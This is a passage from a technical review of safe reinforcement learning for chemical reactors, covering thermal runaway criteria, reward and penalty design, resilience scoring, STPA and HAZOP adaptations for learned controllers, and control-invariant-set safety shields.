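The batch with 315 K coolant never comes near its temperature limit, but two of the three criteria signal a runaway. Kummer explains that general criteria do not account for the maximum temperature a particular system can tolerate. They detect that the reaction is speeding up faster than the cooling, but the batch may run out of reactant before this does any harm.

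There is no agreed definition of a runaway, so the thesis counted a batch as one if more than half of the criteria flagged it, and judged each criterion's reliability against that result. By this measure one of the new criteria, the Modified Dynamic Condition, was the most reliable in the cases studied. Its warnings came neither especially early nor especially late. But a majority vote measures agreement between criteria, and the majority can be wrong. If the three criteria in the table were the only ones used, the harmless batch would count as a runaway, and the inflection point criterion would be marked wrong even though it was right not to flag the batch.

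To remedy this, Kummer developed criteria for individual systems. A genetic programming algorithm repeatedly varied and selected candidate equations to find ones that signalled reliably and early, and only when the batch would exceed its maximum allowable temperature. These equations outperformed the general criteria on the systems they were developed for, but a change of recipe, cooling equipment or temperature limit could invalidate them.

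All these criteria also need information that a thermometer does not measure directly. The first two use the reactant concentration and the reaction rate, which a controller usually has to estimate. Kummer used an extended Kalman filter, which continually corrects a model's estimates with new measurements, and had it estimate the uncertain model parameters too. The inflection point criterion needs only temperature, but it depends on a second derivative, which measurement noise can swamp.

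### From MPC to an agent

Before the RL studies, Kummer added thermal runaway criteria to model predictive control (MPC) as constraints, so the controller could choose only plans whose predicted states satisfied them. The plant was a semi-batch reactor, where one ingredient is fed in gradually and the controller can slow the reaction by slowing the feed.

The prediction has to extend far enough to include the runaway. In the batch with 320 K coolant, a controller predicting 25 seconds ahead would forecast a harmless 328 K. It would have to predict at least 68 seconds ahead, or three of its steps, to forecast the temperature passing 370 K. Kummer set the minimum length from the process safety time, roughly the time between the start of a fault and the accident if nobody intervenes. Researchers in earlier work, described in *safety and risk management*, had used this quantity to design safety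 elements and to determine which actions could still prevent a runaway.

The MPC also had to handle uncertain model parameters. Kummer compared planning for several possible parameter sets at once with planning only for the worst one, and found worst-case planning feasible because each calculation took less time than controllers usually have between actions. With the criterion in place, the reactor could start at a lower temperature and use less energy. Starting cold normally risks a build-up of unreacted feed, but a controller that predicts the build-up can hold back the feed.

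A trained agent makes each decision almost instantly, so calculation time is no longer a problem, but the thermal runaway criterion then has to be built into the reward or a shield.

### Rewarding an agent for satisfying a criterion

The simplest reward subtracts a fixed amount $p$ at every step on which the criterion signals a runaway:

$$r_t = r_{\text{production}} - p \quad \text{if div} > 0.$$

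Penalizing the agent when the divergence becomes positive has a clear advantage over penalizing it at 370 K. An RL agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a penalty, and if it acts every five seconds, about 11 steps pass between the first positive divergence and 370 K. The earlier penalty arrives soon after the action that caused the problem, while the agent can still correct it.

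But the formula can also give the agent a better score for a runaway than for a safe batch. With coolant at 320 K, the agent is penalized about 11 times before the batch passes 370 K, and receives no further penalties if the simulation then stops. With coolant at 315 K, the batch is never in danger, but the divergence stays positive for at least another 110 seconds, so the agent is penalized at least 22 times. The designers could prevent this by adding a large penalty for crossing the limit, or by using a criterion that the harmless batch does not trigger.

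In the continuous version of the reactor, the agent would incur the penalty at every step even if it held the temperature perfectly at the normal operating point of 350 K, because the divergence there is +2.38 per minute. The positive divergence correctly indicates that the reactor would drift away if left alone, but the criterion doesn't account for a controller constantly correcting the drift. The cold steady state at 324.5 K has a negative divergence and no penalty, so an agent with a large enough $p$ would let the reactor go cold and fill with unreacted feed.

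A plain temperature limit is sometimes the better choice. The reactor in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* has a second reaction that releases a great deal of heat and becomes significant at about 480 K. The 480 K limit corresponds to the onset of this reaction, and an agent can obey it without estimating concentrations. However, the limit gives little warning if the first reaction is already heating the reactor quickly.

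### When to intervene, and how much to penalise a runaway

The 2024 Pannonia study used deep Q-learning, which suits decisions between a few options, such as waiting or intervening. A neural network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

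The agent then takes the action with the highest value. For a batch reactor, this amounts to deciding at every step whether waiting one more step is worth the risk.

The size of the penalty affects the answer. Suppose an intervention, such as emergency cooling, spoils a batch worth $B$. A runaway loses the batch as well and carries a penalty $P$. If this is the last chance to intervene and the probability of a runaway is $q$, the agent should intervene when

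$$q > \frac{B}{B+P}.$$

If a batch is worth 100 and the penalty for thermal runaway is 1,000, the agent intervenes when the risk of runaway reaches about 9%. With a penalty of 10,000, it intervenes at about 1%. The penalty therefore determines how much risk the agent accepts, and designers who pick a round number may not notice that they are setting that risk.

In a simulation without noise or uncertainty, the exact size of the penalty would hardly matter. The batch either will or will not run away, so $q$ is 0 or 1, and any positive penalty leads to the same choice. But the agent loses nothing by waiting until the last moment when intervention still works, which comes somewhere above 350 K for the batch with 320 K coolant. A small sensor error would then be enough to make it intervene too late. Designers have to test an agent with noisy measurements and uncertain reaction rates to find out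 how sensitive it is to the penalty.

A slide in Kummer's talk contains the question "How much do I penalise my agent for behaving unsafely?" Other researchers have used very different amounts. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) deducts a fixed 1,000 for a thermal runaway in a simulated polymerisation reactor, while the penalty for the reactor with the 480 K limit was 100,000. The larger penalty is not necessarily stricter, because each is weighed against a different reward. Reporting the penalty as a multiple of the reward the agent can get from one batch or one hour of operation would be more informative.

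*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* uses offline RL, in which the agent learns from recorded data without trying actions on the plant. If the records contain no runaway, the agent never encounters the penalty for one, so raising that penalty from 1,000 to 100,000 has no effect.

A fair test of sensitivity to penalty size would train several agents at each size, because agents also differ by chance. In the study of the reactor with the 480 K limit, the researchers reported that two agents trained with the same algorithm performed differently at the start, one well and the other badly. If those agents had been given different penalties, the researchers could easily have attributed the difference in performance to the penalty.

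### Resilience as a reward

The 2024 study combined RL with resilience engineering, which deals with how a system copes after a disruption. *A General Framework for Resilience Assessment of Process Systems* (Khan, Quddus and Wang, 2022) divides the response into absorption, adaptation and recovery. If a reactor's coolant suddenly warms, the liquid in the reactor absorbs some of the extra heat, the controller adapts by increasing the coolant flow, and the reactor recovers by returning to normal production.

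One common way to turn this into a number is to average the plant's performance over the period after the disruption:

$$R = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \frac{\text{performance}(t)}{\text{normal performance}}\,dt.$$

A plant that runs undisturbed scores 1, and one that stops completely scores 0. This score suits RL because the agent can receive part of it at every step. It also rewards the agent for keeping the reactor running.

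A score based only on production can reward an agent for risking a runaway. Imagine a cooling fault that takes two hours to repair during an eight-hour shift. If the agent shuts the reactor down for the repair, it scores 6/8, or 0.75. If it runs the reactor at 80% of normal production during the repair, it scores 0.95 unless there is a runaway. Even if a runaway reduces the whole shift's score to 0, continuing has the higher expected score until the probability of a runaway exceeds 21%. The score reflects lost production but not deaths or a wrecked building, so a runaway needs its own penalty or a hard limit.

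Emergency equipment also makes the score harder to interpret. *Multiparametric resilience assessment of chemical process systems incorporating process dynamics* (Sun, Qi and colleagues, 2025) includes independent protection layers in its assessment. This makes sense for judging a whole plant, but a simulated interlock could prevent an accident that the agent failed to avoid, and the agent would still get a good score. To measure the safety of the agent itself, designers could also run each test with the interlock switched off, much as Danko and colleagues simulated their reactor with and without its control system.

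Researchers have also combined resilience with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on a continuous stirred-tank reactor. PPO adjusts the policy directly and can choose any coolant setting within a range, while deep Q-learning picks from a list. PPO also limits how much each round of training can change the policy. In a common version, the agent gains nothing by raising an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round. This limit makes training more stable but does not restrict what the agent does to the reactor.

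The researchers trained the PPO agent to keep the reactor at a desired steady state and incorporated a resilience calculation into its training. They report that the agent considerably outperformed a PID controller and nonlinear MPC in efficiency and stability. The MPC result is surprising because an MPC controller with an accurate model, a long enough horizon and the same objective should be very hard to beat. The agent's advantage may have come from a difference in one of these. Efficiency and stability also measure ordinary control, and an agent can do well on both in routine tests yet fail in the rare situations that lead to a runaway.

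The Pannonia agent decides whether a batch needs intervention, while the PPO agent continuously regulates a reactor. Because these tasks differ, each agent would need its own table of unsafe control actions.

### A hazard chosen in advance

The Pannonia researchers identified their hazard from past accidents and years of work on runaway. Kummer's thesis was motivated by fatal accidents, including a runaway polymerisation reaction in 2012. The PPO study also started from loss of reactor control, which it attributed to human error or controller failure. Neither began by using HAZOP guidewords or STPA's unsafe control actions to search for hazards.

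Thermal runaway is an obvious danger in any reactor that releases heat, and a HAZOP team would almost certainly list it. *Model-Based Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control for Safety-Critical Chemical Reactors* calls a cooling fault the most threatening fault in such a reactor. Recorded accidents probably understate the problem. In *OPPENENSI VÉLEMÉNY*, a review of Kummer's thesis, functional safety engineer Madar points out that there are no reliable statistics on runaways that operators or automatic protection stopped in time.

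A runaway criterion, like the safety index of Marques and Alvarez, depends on the reactor's state, so it also covers causes of runaway that nobody has listed. For a single well-understood reaction, a HAZOP might add little to the criterion itself.

A HAZOP could add much more about what the agent can do. A runaway criterion can signal that cooling has failed, but an agent that can only adjust the coolant valve cannot respond if the pump has stopped. *Model-Based Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control for Safety-Critical Chemical Reactors* recommends a "plan B", possibly a "plan C", and explicit conditions for using each. The safeguards column of a HAZOP prompts a team to think of such alternatives, which the designers could then add to the agent's actions.

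*Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes an accident with several causes that lie outside the criterion. The company had changed its process from semi-batch to full batch and made it larger without following its procedures for managing change. It had not resolved problems with temperature control. In 1989 its research unit had recommended a shutdown system and tests of the reaction rate, the decomposition of the product and the pressure rise, but the production site adopted none of these recommendations. The rupture disks were too small for either of the two foreseeable runaway reactions.

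An agent trained on the original semi-batch process could have learned to stop the feed whenever a criterion indicated danger, but this would have had no effect after the change to full batch. Without the recommended tests, the simulator and the criterion might also have left out the decomposition reaction. A HAZOP of the changed process would have given a team a chance to raise both problems.

The shortcut also misses hazards other than runaway. A reactor can overfill, leak a toxic chemical or receive the wrong ingredient while its temperature stays normal.

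Runaway criteria and hazard studies can be used together, and some of the necessary work already exists. Kummer has also published simulation methods for analysing process malfunctions and supporting safety analysis. Almousa, Hoseyni and Cordiner add resilience to HAZOP in *Incorporating Resilience into HAZOP to Enhance Process Safety in Industrial Facilities*. A team could use the HAZOP to choose the disruptions, train the agent on all of them, and apply the runaway criterion only to the rows whose consequence is runaway.

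Kummer's next step is to try RL on a laboratory pilot plant. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Temperature Control of Lab-Scale Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor* suggests one way to do this. It trained its agent on a model that predicts a laboratory reactor's temperature from data, which reduced the need for equations describing the chemistry. This approach is difficult to apply to runaway because nobody would want to let the reactor run away to collect the data. The model would have to learn normal operation from measurements and dangerous conditions from the equations or separate small-scale tests.

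## STPA and HAZOP adapted to learned controllers

No published study appears to apply STPA or HAZOP directly to an RL or neural controller on a simulated chemical process. A limited search of arXiv and the web found none for a reactor, a distillation column, the Tennessee Eastman plant, an electrolyser or a water-treatment plant.

An earlier survey, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), also lacks chemical plant studies among the 31 papers it collected that apply STPA to learning or autonomous systems. Eleven are about self-driving vehicles, and most of the rest are about ships, robots and drones. The survey's search ended in early 2023 and looked for phrases such as "machine learning" in titles and abstracts, so it could have missed a paper that used only the words "reinforcement learning".

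The closest study to an STPA of an RL controller on a chemical process comes from medicine. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts applied STPA to an RL algorithm that decides how much insulin an artificial pancreas injects. Like a reactor controller, the algorithm sets a flow into a system that responds with a delay. The paper is also one of the few that record how long such work takes. The analysts met bi-weekly from February to August 2023 and completed two analyses. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* is closer to the process industries. It applies STPA to the control loop that keeps molten metal at the right level in a casting mould, but the controller is conventional.

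The methods made for learned controllers were therefore developed on drones, cars, submarines and aircraft, and chemical engineers would have to adapt them.

### RL-STPA on a delivery drone

*RL-STPA* keeps the first step of STPA and changes most of the others. Researchers at Michigan Technological University, the company ARiA and the US Army's DEVCOM developed the method. They argue that a policy trained end to end has no separate parts to draw in a control structure, so they divide the mission into phases instead. They then look for loss scenarios by testing the policy in simulation under worsening conditions.

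The test case is a simulated quadrotor that delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 m/s and leave the package within 0.5 m of the target. The three hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The developers used PPO to train the agent on the whole mission for 20 million time steps.

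From successful flights they identified three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The agent still learns the mission as a whole, because good behaviour may depend on how the phases fit together. Only the tests are separate. In the obstacle test, the drone starts a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach the same distance on the far side. A penalty used only for this test scores how close it comes:

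$$\text{penalty} = -5\,\frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{lidar}}$ is the distance measured by the drone's laser range finder and $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the required distance. The score is −1 at 0.20 m and −5 on contact. Beyond 0.25 m the formula as printed gives a bonus, so it presumably applies only within that distance.

The developers then wrote four unsafe control actions for obstacle avoidance:

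- the agent does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching;
- the agent makes an avoidance manoeuvre when no obstacle is there;
- the agent starts to avoid the obstacle too late;
- the agent does not avoid it strongly enough to keep a safe distance.

The agent sends a stream of flight commands, which may or may not take the drone round the tree. It cannot send "avoid obstacle" as a command. The developers acknowledge this and suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term. The fourth entry also concerns strength, whereas STPA uses that place for commands with the wrong duration.

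Next comes perturbation testing, in which the developers disturb the simulation and watch for failures. They list eight kinds of disturbance: sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delayed measurements, slow actuators, noisy actuators, wind, fog and moving obstacles. At five levels each, these make 390,625 combinations, and 20 flights of each would take almost eight million flights. The method therefore searches a grid of disturbances but samples the important regions more heavily, which the developers call coverage-guided testing. For the drone, they report results for wind and for a change of obstacle:

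| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind at 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind at 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind at 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, wind at 18 m/s | 40% |
| Cluster of three trees, no wind | 90% |

They attribute the failures mainly to the fourth unsafe control action. In the 9 m/s wind, the agent sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly.

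The developers conclude from these results that the agent is safe to deploy near obstacles like those in training and in winds up to 4.5 m/s. The evidence for this limit is thin. The baseline test had only 20 flights, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the 95% success rate in a 4.5 m/s wind also comes from 20 flights, the true failure rate in that wind could be above 20%. The drone also came closer than 0.25 m to the tree even without wind. The developers count those flights as successes because the drone did not crash, but coming too close is the first hazard on their list.

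### What retraining changed

The last step uses the hazards to revise the training. The developers added a curriculum, a series of training stages of increasing difficulty, with three million time steps at each wind level. They also changed the reward (reward shaping) so that the agent loses points for coming too close to an obstacle.

*RL-STPA* leaves the results of retraining to future work, but Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues had already reported one such result in a 2025 talk, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. If each figure comes from 20 flights, successes rose from 11 to 19, which is very unlikely to be chance. The talk labels the 55% condition "heavy wind", but in the paper heavy wind gave 40% and medium wind 55%, so the wind speed is uncertain.

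The result shows that a failure found by testing can guide retraining, at least when the fault is as easy to simulate as wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report how the retrained agent flew around the three-tree cluster, or whether it kept its distance better in still air. The method does provide for retesting by returning to the subtasks after each round of retraining.

### The same steps on a reactor start-up

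This subsection illustrates RL-STPA by applying its steps to the textbook reactor from the worked example, using hand calculations and a simple rule in place of a trained policy.

Suppose the reactor is in its cold steady state, at 324.5 K with 0.88 mol/L of unreacted feed, and the agent has to bring it to the normal 350 K and 0.5 mol/L. The hazards are still exceeding 370 K and filling with unreacted feed. The start-up has three subtasks. The agent first warms the reactor with warm coolant, then "catches" the reaction by switching to cold coolant once the reaction can heat the tank by itself, and finally settles the reactor at 350 K.

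The unsafe control actions for the coolant could be:

| Type | Unsafe control action during start-up | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Agent does not switch to cold coolant once the reaction heats the tank by itself | Above 370 K |
| Given | Agent switches to cold coolant while the reactor is still warming up | Unreacted feed |
| Wrong time | Agent switches after the coldest coolant can no longer stop the heating | Above 370 K |
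| Wrong duration | Agent returns to warm coolant before the extra reactant has been used up | Above 370 K |

A simple rule shows how much time the agent has. The rule keeps the coolant at 315 K until the thermometer shows 345 K, then drops it to 280 K. The reactor reaches 345 K after about 36 seconds, with 0.8 mol/L of reactant left, and the cold coolant starts to cool it at once. If the rule waited until 350 K, about four seconds later, even the coldest coolant could not stop the temperature from rising. The reactor would heat at about 15 K/min, then faster, and would pass 370 K in less than a minute.

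The constraint from the worked example would not prevent this, because it applies only above 352 K, a threshold that suited a reactor at its normal concentration. During start-up the tank holds more reactant, so a switch that would be early in normal operation is too late. An analyst who considers start-up as a separate subtask has a good chance of noticing the difference.

The division into subtasks can also hide a hazard if the tests start from the wrong state. If a tester checks the "catch" subtask by starting the reactor at 350 K with the normal 0.5 mol/L, the cold coolant cools it at about 42 K/min and the late switch looks harmless. The danger comes from reactant left over from the warm-up, so the test has to begin with whatever concentration the warm-up produces. A drone test that always starts at a fixed distance from the tree has a similar weakness, because it may not include the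 speeds at which the drone arrives there from the previous phase.

Perturbation testing would come next. A thermometer that reads 2 K low makes the rule switch at a true 347 K, and the reactor still cools. A three-second delay in the coolant lets the temperature reach about 348 K before it falls, which is also safe. With both faults, the cold coolant arrives when the reactor is at about 351 K, and the reactor runs away. The rule would pass tests of one disturbance at a time, so the combinations in the grid are needed to find this failure.

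The results could lead to an operating limit, such as no start-up when the coolant takes more than a second to respond. They could also change the training. A curriculum might begin with a perfect thermometer and instant cooling, then gradually add error and delay. For the reward, a suitable penalty would be based on how fast the reactor would heat with the coldest coolant on:

$$m = 209.2\,k(T)\,c + (350 - T) + 2.092\,(280 - T).$$

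The agent would lose points whenever $m$ is above zero, which means that full cooling could no longer stop the temperature from rising. This threshold is about 356.7 K at 0.5 mol/L and about 345 K at 0.88 mol/L, so the same formula covers normal operation and start-up. The agent would need an estimate of the concentration, because the two cases cannot be distinguished by temperature alone.

### Inside the network and its development

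*RL-STPA* treats the policy as a black box. DeepSTPA, by Qi and colleagues, instead adds the layers of the neural network to the control structure. It also adds the stages of development, from preparing the simulator and the reward to training, evaluation and deployment. Only two of the 31 papers Qi and colleagues surveyed had modelled development at all.

The DeepSTPA case study is an automatic emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network, the kind of network used in the Pannonia study of batch reactors. Ordinary STPA finds that the network may fail to send the correct braking signal, and DeepSTPA adds possible causes. A developer may write a reward function that omits a secondary goal, or choose bad training settings. An early layer may reduce the camera image too coarsely and lose information. The network may also misestimate the value of the best action.

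The entries about development would be useful for a reactor. "Developer provides a simulator without the second reaction" describes the error an agent trained on the T2 chemist's data would have inherited. "Developer provides a reward that penalises only high temperatures" describes an agent that lets unreacted feed build up. An analyst who studied only the finished controller would have no natural place to record either.

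The entries about layers are less convincing. "The kernel size is too large" has no context, so an analyst cannot tell from it in which traffic situation the brake would fail. The resulting requirements are general training advice, such as balancing exploration against use of what the agent already knows, and storing past experience for reuse. Developers of a deep Q-network would normally do both without a hazard study.

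DeepSTPA's developers rate its time and cost as "high" and those of ordinary STPA as "low", but do not give hours. They rate its coverage of hazards as comprehensive and that of STPA as partial. These ratings are the developers' own judgements, and the extra hazards DeepSTPA finds come largely from drawing a larger control structure.

HAZOP has a similar extension called HILLS. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition network to find a dock. They divided the system into 11 nodes on three levels: the vehicle, the development of its network, and the inside of the network. They also added five guidewords ("wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable") and gave old ones new meanings, so that "less" can mean too little data as well as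 too little water.

Three rows show how the levels differ:

| Level | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | "No" + action | Erratic path | Camera briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second system |
| Development | "Wrong" + label | Low accuracy | People mislabel training images | Check labels against the true objects |
| Network | "Wrong" + feature extraction | Lost image information | Unsuitable setting in one layer | Choose a different type of layer |

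The first row could appear in any HAZOP, and an engineer could test its safeguard by switching off the camera. The third row has the same weakness as DeepSTPA's entries about layers. To limit the work, analysts can stop before the innermost level if safeguards on the outer levels already deal with every hazard. Qi, Conmy and colleagues do not report how long the study took. They left out the vehicle's motion planner, which used deep RL, so the published example covers a network that recognises objects, not one that chooses actions.

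HILLS would probably be the easiest of these methods to introduce at a chemical company, because its worksheet has the columns HAZOP teams already use. A team could add one node for the simulator and another for the reward. "Less" + "training data above 190°C" might have been a useful row for an agent meant to run the T2 process. "Incomplete" + "reward" would prompt the team to compare the reward with the list of hazards, term by term.

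### The system around a neural pilot

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a controller that chooses actions. In a hypothetical flight test, a neural network trained with RL flies an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. Run-time assurance, the aerospace term for a kind of shield, corrects the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the permitted airspace. A separate monitor and a human safety pilot can take over from both the network and the run-time assurance. The team did the analysis before building the system, to determine its requirements.

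They analysed the signals between these parts one at a time. One row, on the neural network's signal, links a hazard to the reward. The unsafe control action is a command that would cause a collision, a loss of control or a departure from the permitted airspace, and the possible cause is training that ignores safety constraints. The requirement is to train the network with penalties, keep the shield on during training, or both.

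Hobbs and colleagues also divided the constraints between the shield and the penalties. The shield strictly enforces separation from the other aircraft. Penalties discourage behaviour whose risk grows with time, such as flying in the other aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind it. Crossing the jet wash quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. The constraints on a reactor could be divided similarly, so that the shield keeps the reactor from passing the point of no return and the reward penalises a few minutes of off-specification product.

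Hobbs and colleagues found problems with the shield itself. The shield has no information about jet wash, so it could steer the aircraft into the wash while avoiding a collision. They assign that risk to the safety pilot. The reactor's shield had a similar fault when its margin against overheating pushed the reactor towards the cold state. Another row of the analysis covers switching the shield off and then on again when the two aircraft are already too close. The shield may then have no safe command to send, so the controls must warn the crew before they switch it back on. Operators who bypass a reactor's shield during maintenance could create the same situation.

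The appendix has five requirements for the neural network's signal to the shield and 16 for the shield's signal to the next component. Most of what the analysts could specify lay outside the network. Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress in a multi-year effort, even though it covers only one manoeuvre by two aircraft, in daylight and good weather, with a pilot on board. A study of a full chemical plant might take longer, although many of the requirements, such as synchronised clocks and checks for implausible sensor readings, would carry over to other systems.

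### RL as a tool for hazard search

An RL agent can also do part of the analyst's work. *STPA-RL* (2024) reverses the purpose of the similarly named RL-STPA by using RL to find loss scenarios for an ordinary system, in this case the sliding doors between a railway platform and the track.

The analysts carried out the first three steps of STPA by hand and then turned the results into a simulation. The train doors have four positions, the train can be stopped, ready to depart or moving, and an obstacle is either present or absent. In each of the resulting 24 states the agent can open or close the doors, which gives 48 state-action pairs, half of them hazardous. The agent gains a point for a safe action, and an unsafe one ends the episode.

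The researchers trained the agent for 1,000 episodes, then ran it for another 1,000 and recorded the steps that led to each hazard. They grouped these into 38 loss scenarios. In one, the train is stopped and the doors are opening. The doors finish opening and the train becomes ready to depart, but the controller sends another "open" command when it should send "close". Doors left open as the train prepares to leave were the most common hazard in the tests, at 38% of those recorded. Among the hazardous pairs, however, the most common hazard was doors closing on a person or object.

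These percentages describe the mistakes of this agent in this simulation, not how often real platform doors would fail. The agent had learned to act safely, and it reached hazards because its policy still chose some actions at random. The recorded paths also give only part of an STPA loss scenario, the sequence of events. An analyst still has to explain why a real controller would send "open", for example because it had the wrong information about the train.

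With only 48 pairs, a short program could list every hazardous one without any learning. An RL search would be more useful where the order of events matters and there are too many sequences to list. The second reactor that Rodríguez and Díaz studied had 243 combinations of valve settings, so a sequence of ten combinations has $243^{10}$ possibilities, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$. An agent could learn which early settings tend to lead to hazards and concentrate on those.

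Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control systems, has patented a way to identify hazards in process plants. *AI-Powered Safety* (Leonida, 2025) describes two agents that work on a simulated plant. The first changes conditions such as pressure or composition to cause a failure, and the second tries to prevent it with measures such as alarms and shutdowns. Both improve with repetition. In an interview in Industrial Distribution's *Using AI to Identify Safety Hazards at Schneider Electric*, the company said it intends the tool to automate a HAZOP. Three related patents were pending when Chemical Engineering covered the announcement.

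The patent comes closer than any other work in this section to combining HAZOP, RL and a simulated process. But its agents search for hazards and test safeguards, so the HAZOP is not a study of a learned controller. Leonida reports no trial on a particular plant, and the company had no commercial product at the time, according to IIoT World's *AI and Process Safety*.

The same article reports a claim by Schneider's Chris Stogner that AI removes the bias experts bring from past experience. An attacking agent might well try combinations that a team would dismiss, such as the slightly wrong thermometer and slightly slow coolant in the start-up example. But people still choose what the agent may change, what the simulator contains and which states count as unsafe. The agent would also need a reward for finding different failures, or it could score well by repeating the easiest one.

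A HAZOP team can therefore ask whether a hazard is missing from the simulator, while an attacking agent can try far more sequences within it. Engineers could also use the agent to attack a neural controller. This would be a form of falsification, an automated search for inputs that make a controller break a stated requirement (see "Searching for failures of neural controllers on a simulated reactor").

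### Experiments or the control structure

STPA analysts normally look for loss scenarios by following the control structure, but *RL-STPA* explicitly uses experiments for this step instead. A critic could reasonably ask whether the result is still STPA or a set of robustness tests organized under STPA's headings.

One reason for the criticism is that experiments test only a sample of conditions, whereas analysts using STPA consider the worst case. An analyst can write down "agent reacts too weakly in a strong gust" without knowing how often it happens, but a tester who doesn't simulate gusts will never see it. Experiments also depend on the simulator, as the developers acknowledge, and are not guaranteed to find every loss scenario.

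A second reason is that people or equipment outside the agent may have to enforce the limits a study produces. The drone study ends with a wind limit of 4.5 m/s. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, each constraint that analysts choose to deal with should have at least one controller responsible for it, either an automatic safeguard or a person. Here, that controller has to measure the wind and stop the launch if the wind is too strong. The drone's listed sensors are a laser range finder, satellite navigation and a motion sensor, none of which measures wind directly. An operator launching the drone in a 9 m/s wind is an obvious unsafe control action, but a list of flight phases doesn't include the operator. A limit on coolant delay during a reactor start-up would also need a person or safeguard to check the delay.

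The reply is that a neural policy leaves an analyst little else to examine. In the row for their neural pilot, Hobbs and colleagues give the cause as "training that does not consider safety constraints". It is reasonable to fix that, but it does not tell a test pilot when to expect a bad command. Experiments in the drone study provided that kind of detail, showing that the policy coped with a wind of 4.5 m/s and often failed at 9 m/s.

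This reply justifies adding experiments but not dropping the control structure. Thomas (2024), applying STPA to an autonomous aircraft, draws the software as a controller with a process model and a decision-making part, as he does the remote operator. He can then ask the four standard questions about the software's commands without reading its code. In the neural pilot study, the 16 requirements for the shield also came from following signals through the control structure. One of them concerns switching the shield back on, and test flights with the shield working properly would not have produced it, however many were run.

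In STPA's last step, the control structure is a better guide than experiments to faults in sensors, safeguards, communication and human decisions. Experiments are more useful for faults inside the policy, where the only alternative so far is the kind of entry about layers that DeepSTPA produces. For the reactor start-up, an analyst following the signals would ask about a thermometer that reads low and coolant that arrives late, but would need a simulation to find that the reactor survives either fault alone but not both together.

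None of these studies compares the approaches on the same learned controller. A fair comparison would resemble the test of HAZOP and STPA on the fertiliser plant. One team would analyse the control structure without running the agent, and another would only run tests. Each team would then count the hazards that only the other had found.

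## Shields and constraints on simulated reactors and columns

Most researchers in safe RL for chemical processes start from a given limit, such as a maximum temperature, and look for ways to make an agent stay within it. They have the simulated plants that the studies in the previous section lacked, but they seldom have a hazard study to identify which limits matter.

An agent can break a limit during training or in use. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* uses "constrained RL" for methods that build limits into the policy, and "safe RL" for the wider field that also tries to prevent unsafe exploration during training. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, and the studies below mostly report only the violations that occur after training. Violations during training would matter if engineers kept training the agent on a real plant, as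 some of these researchers propose.

### Control invariant sets

The worked example mentioned control invariant sets, the regions that a controller can keep a process inside for ever. Formally, a set $R$ is control invariant if

$$x_k \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a } u_k \in U \text{ with } f(x_k, u_k) \in R,$$

where $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the action, $U$ the range of possible actions and $f$ the model of the process.

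Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, calculated the largest control invariant set for the textbook reactor, which had to stay between 345 and 355 K. The set excludes some states within those limits. At 354 K and 0.7 mol/L, for example, even the coldest coolant allowed, at 285 K, cannot stop the reactor from passing 355 K within two seconds.

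During training, every episode started inside the set, the agent lost reward for leaving it, and after each exit the simulation went back one step so that the agent could try again from the same state. These agents failed in an average of 8.42% of test episodes, the rate given in the worked example. Agents trained with only the temperature and concentration limits left the set in 34.30% of test episodes, which fell to 14.58% with five times as much training.

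Even the lower rate is far too high for a reactor, so Bo and colleagues added a "Safety Supervisor" for use after training. It predicts the next state before each action reaches the reactor. If the prediction falls outside the set, the agent immediately learns from the mistake and proposes another action. After a fixed number of attempts, the supervisor takes a safe action from a table prepared in advance. The reactor stayed inside the set in all 10,000 episodes of this test. The extra learning caused no violations because the rejected actions never reached the reactor. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for RL in general, partly because an agent that trains with a filter learns to allow for the filter's corrections.

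Bo and colleagues also prove that the supervisor keeps the reactor inside the set, but the proof assumes the agent has unlimited attempts. In their tests with disturbances, each round of learning took about two seconds and the reactor needed a new command every six seconds. This left time for two rounds, so in practice the guarantee depends on the backup table.

With disturbances, one prediction is not enough. The supervisor has to look for the worst disturbance $w$ within an assumed range $W$:

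$$J = \max_{w \in W}\; \max_i \,\big(A_i\,\hat{x}_{k+1} - b_i\big).$$

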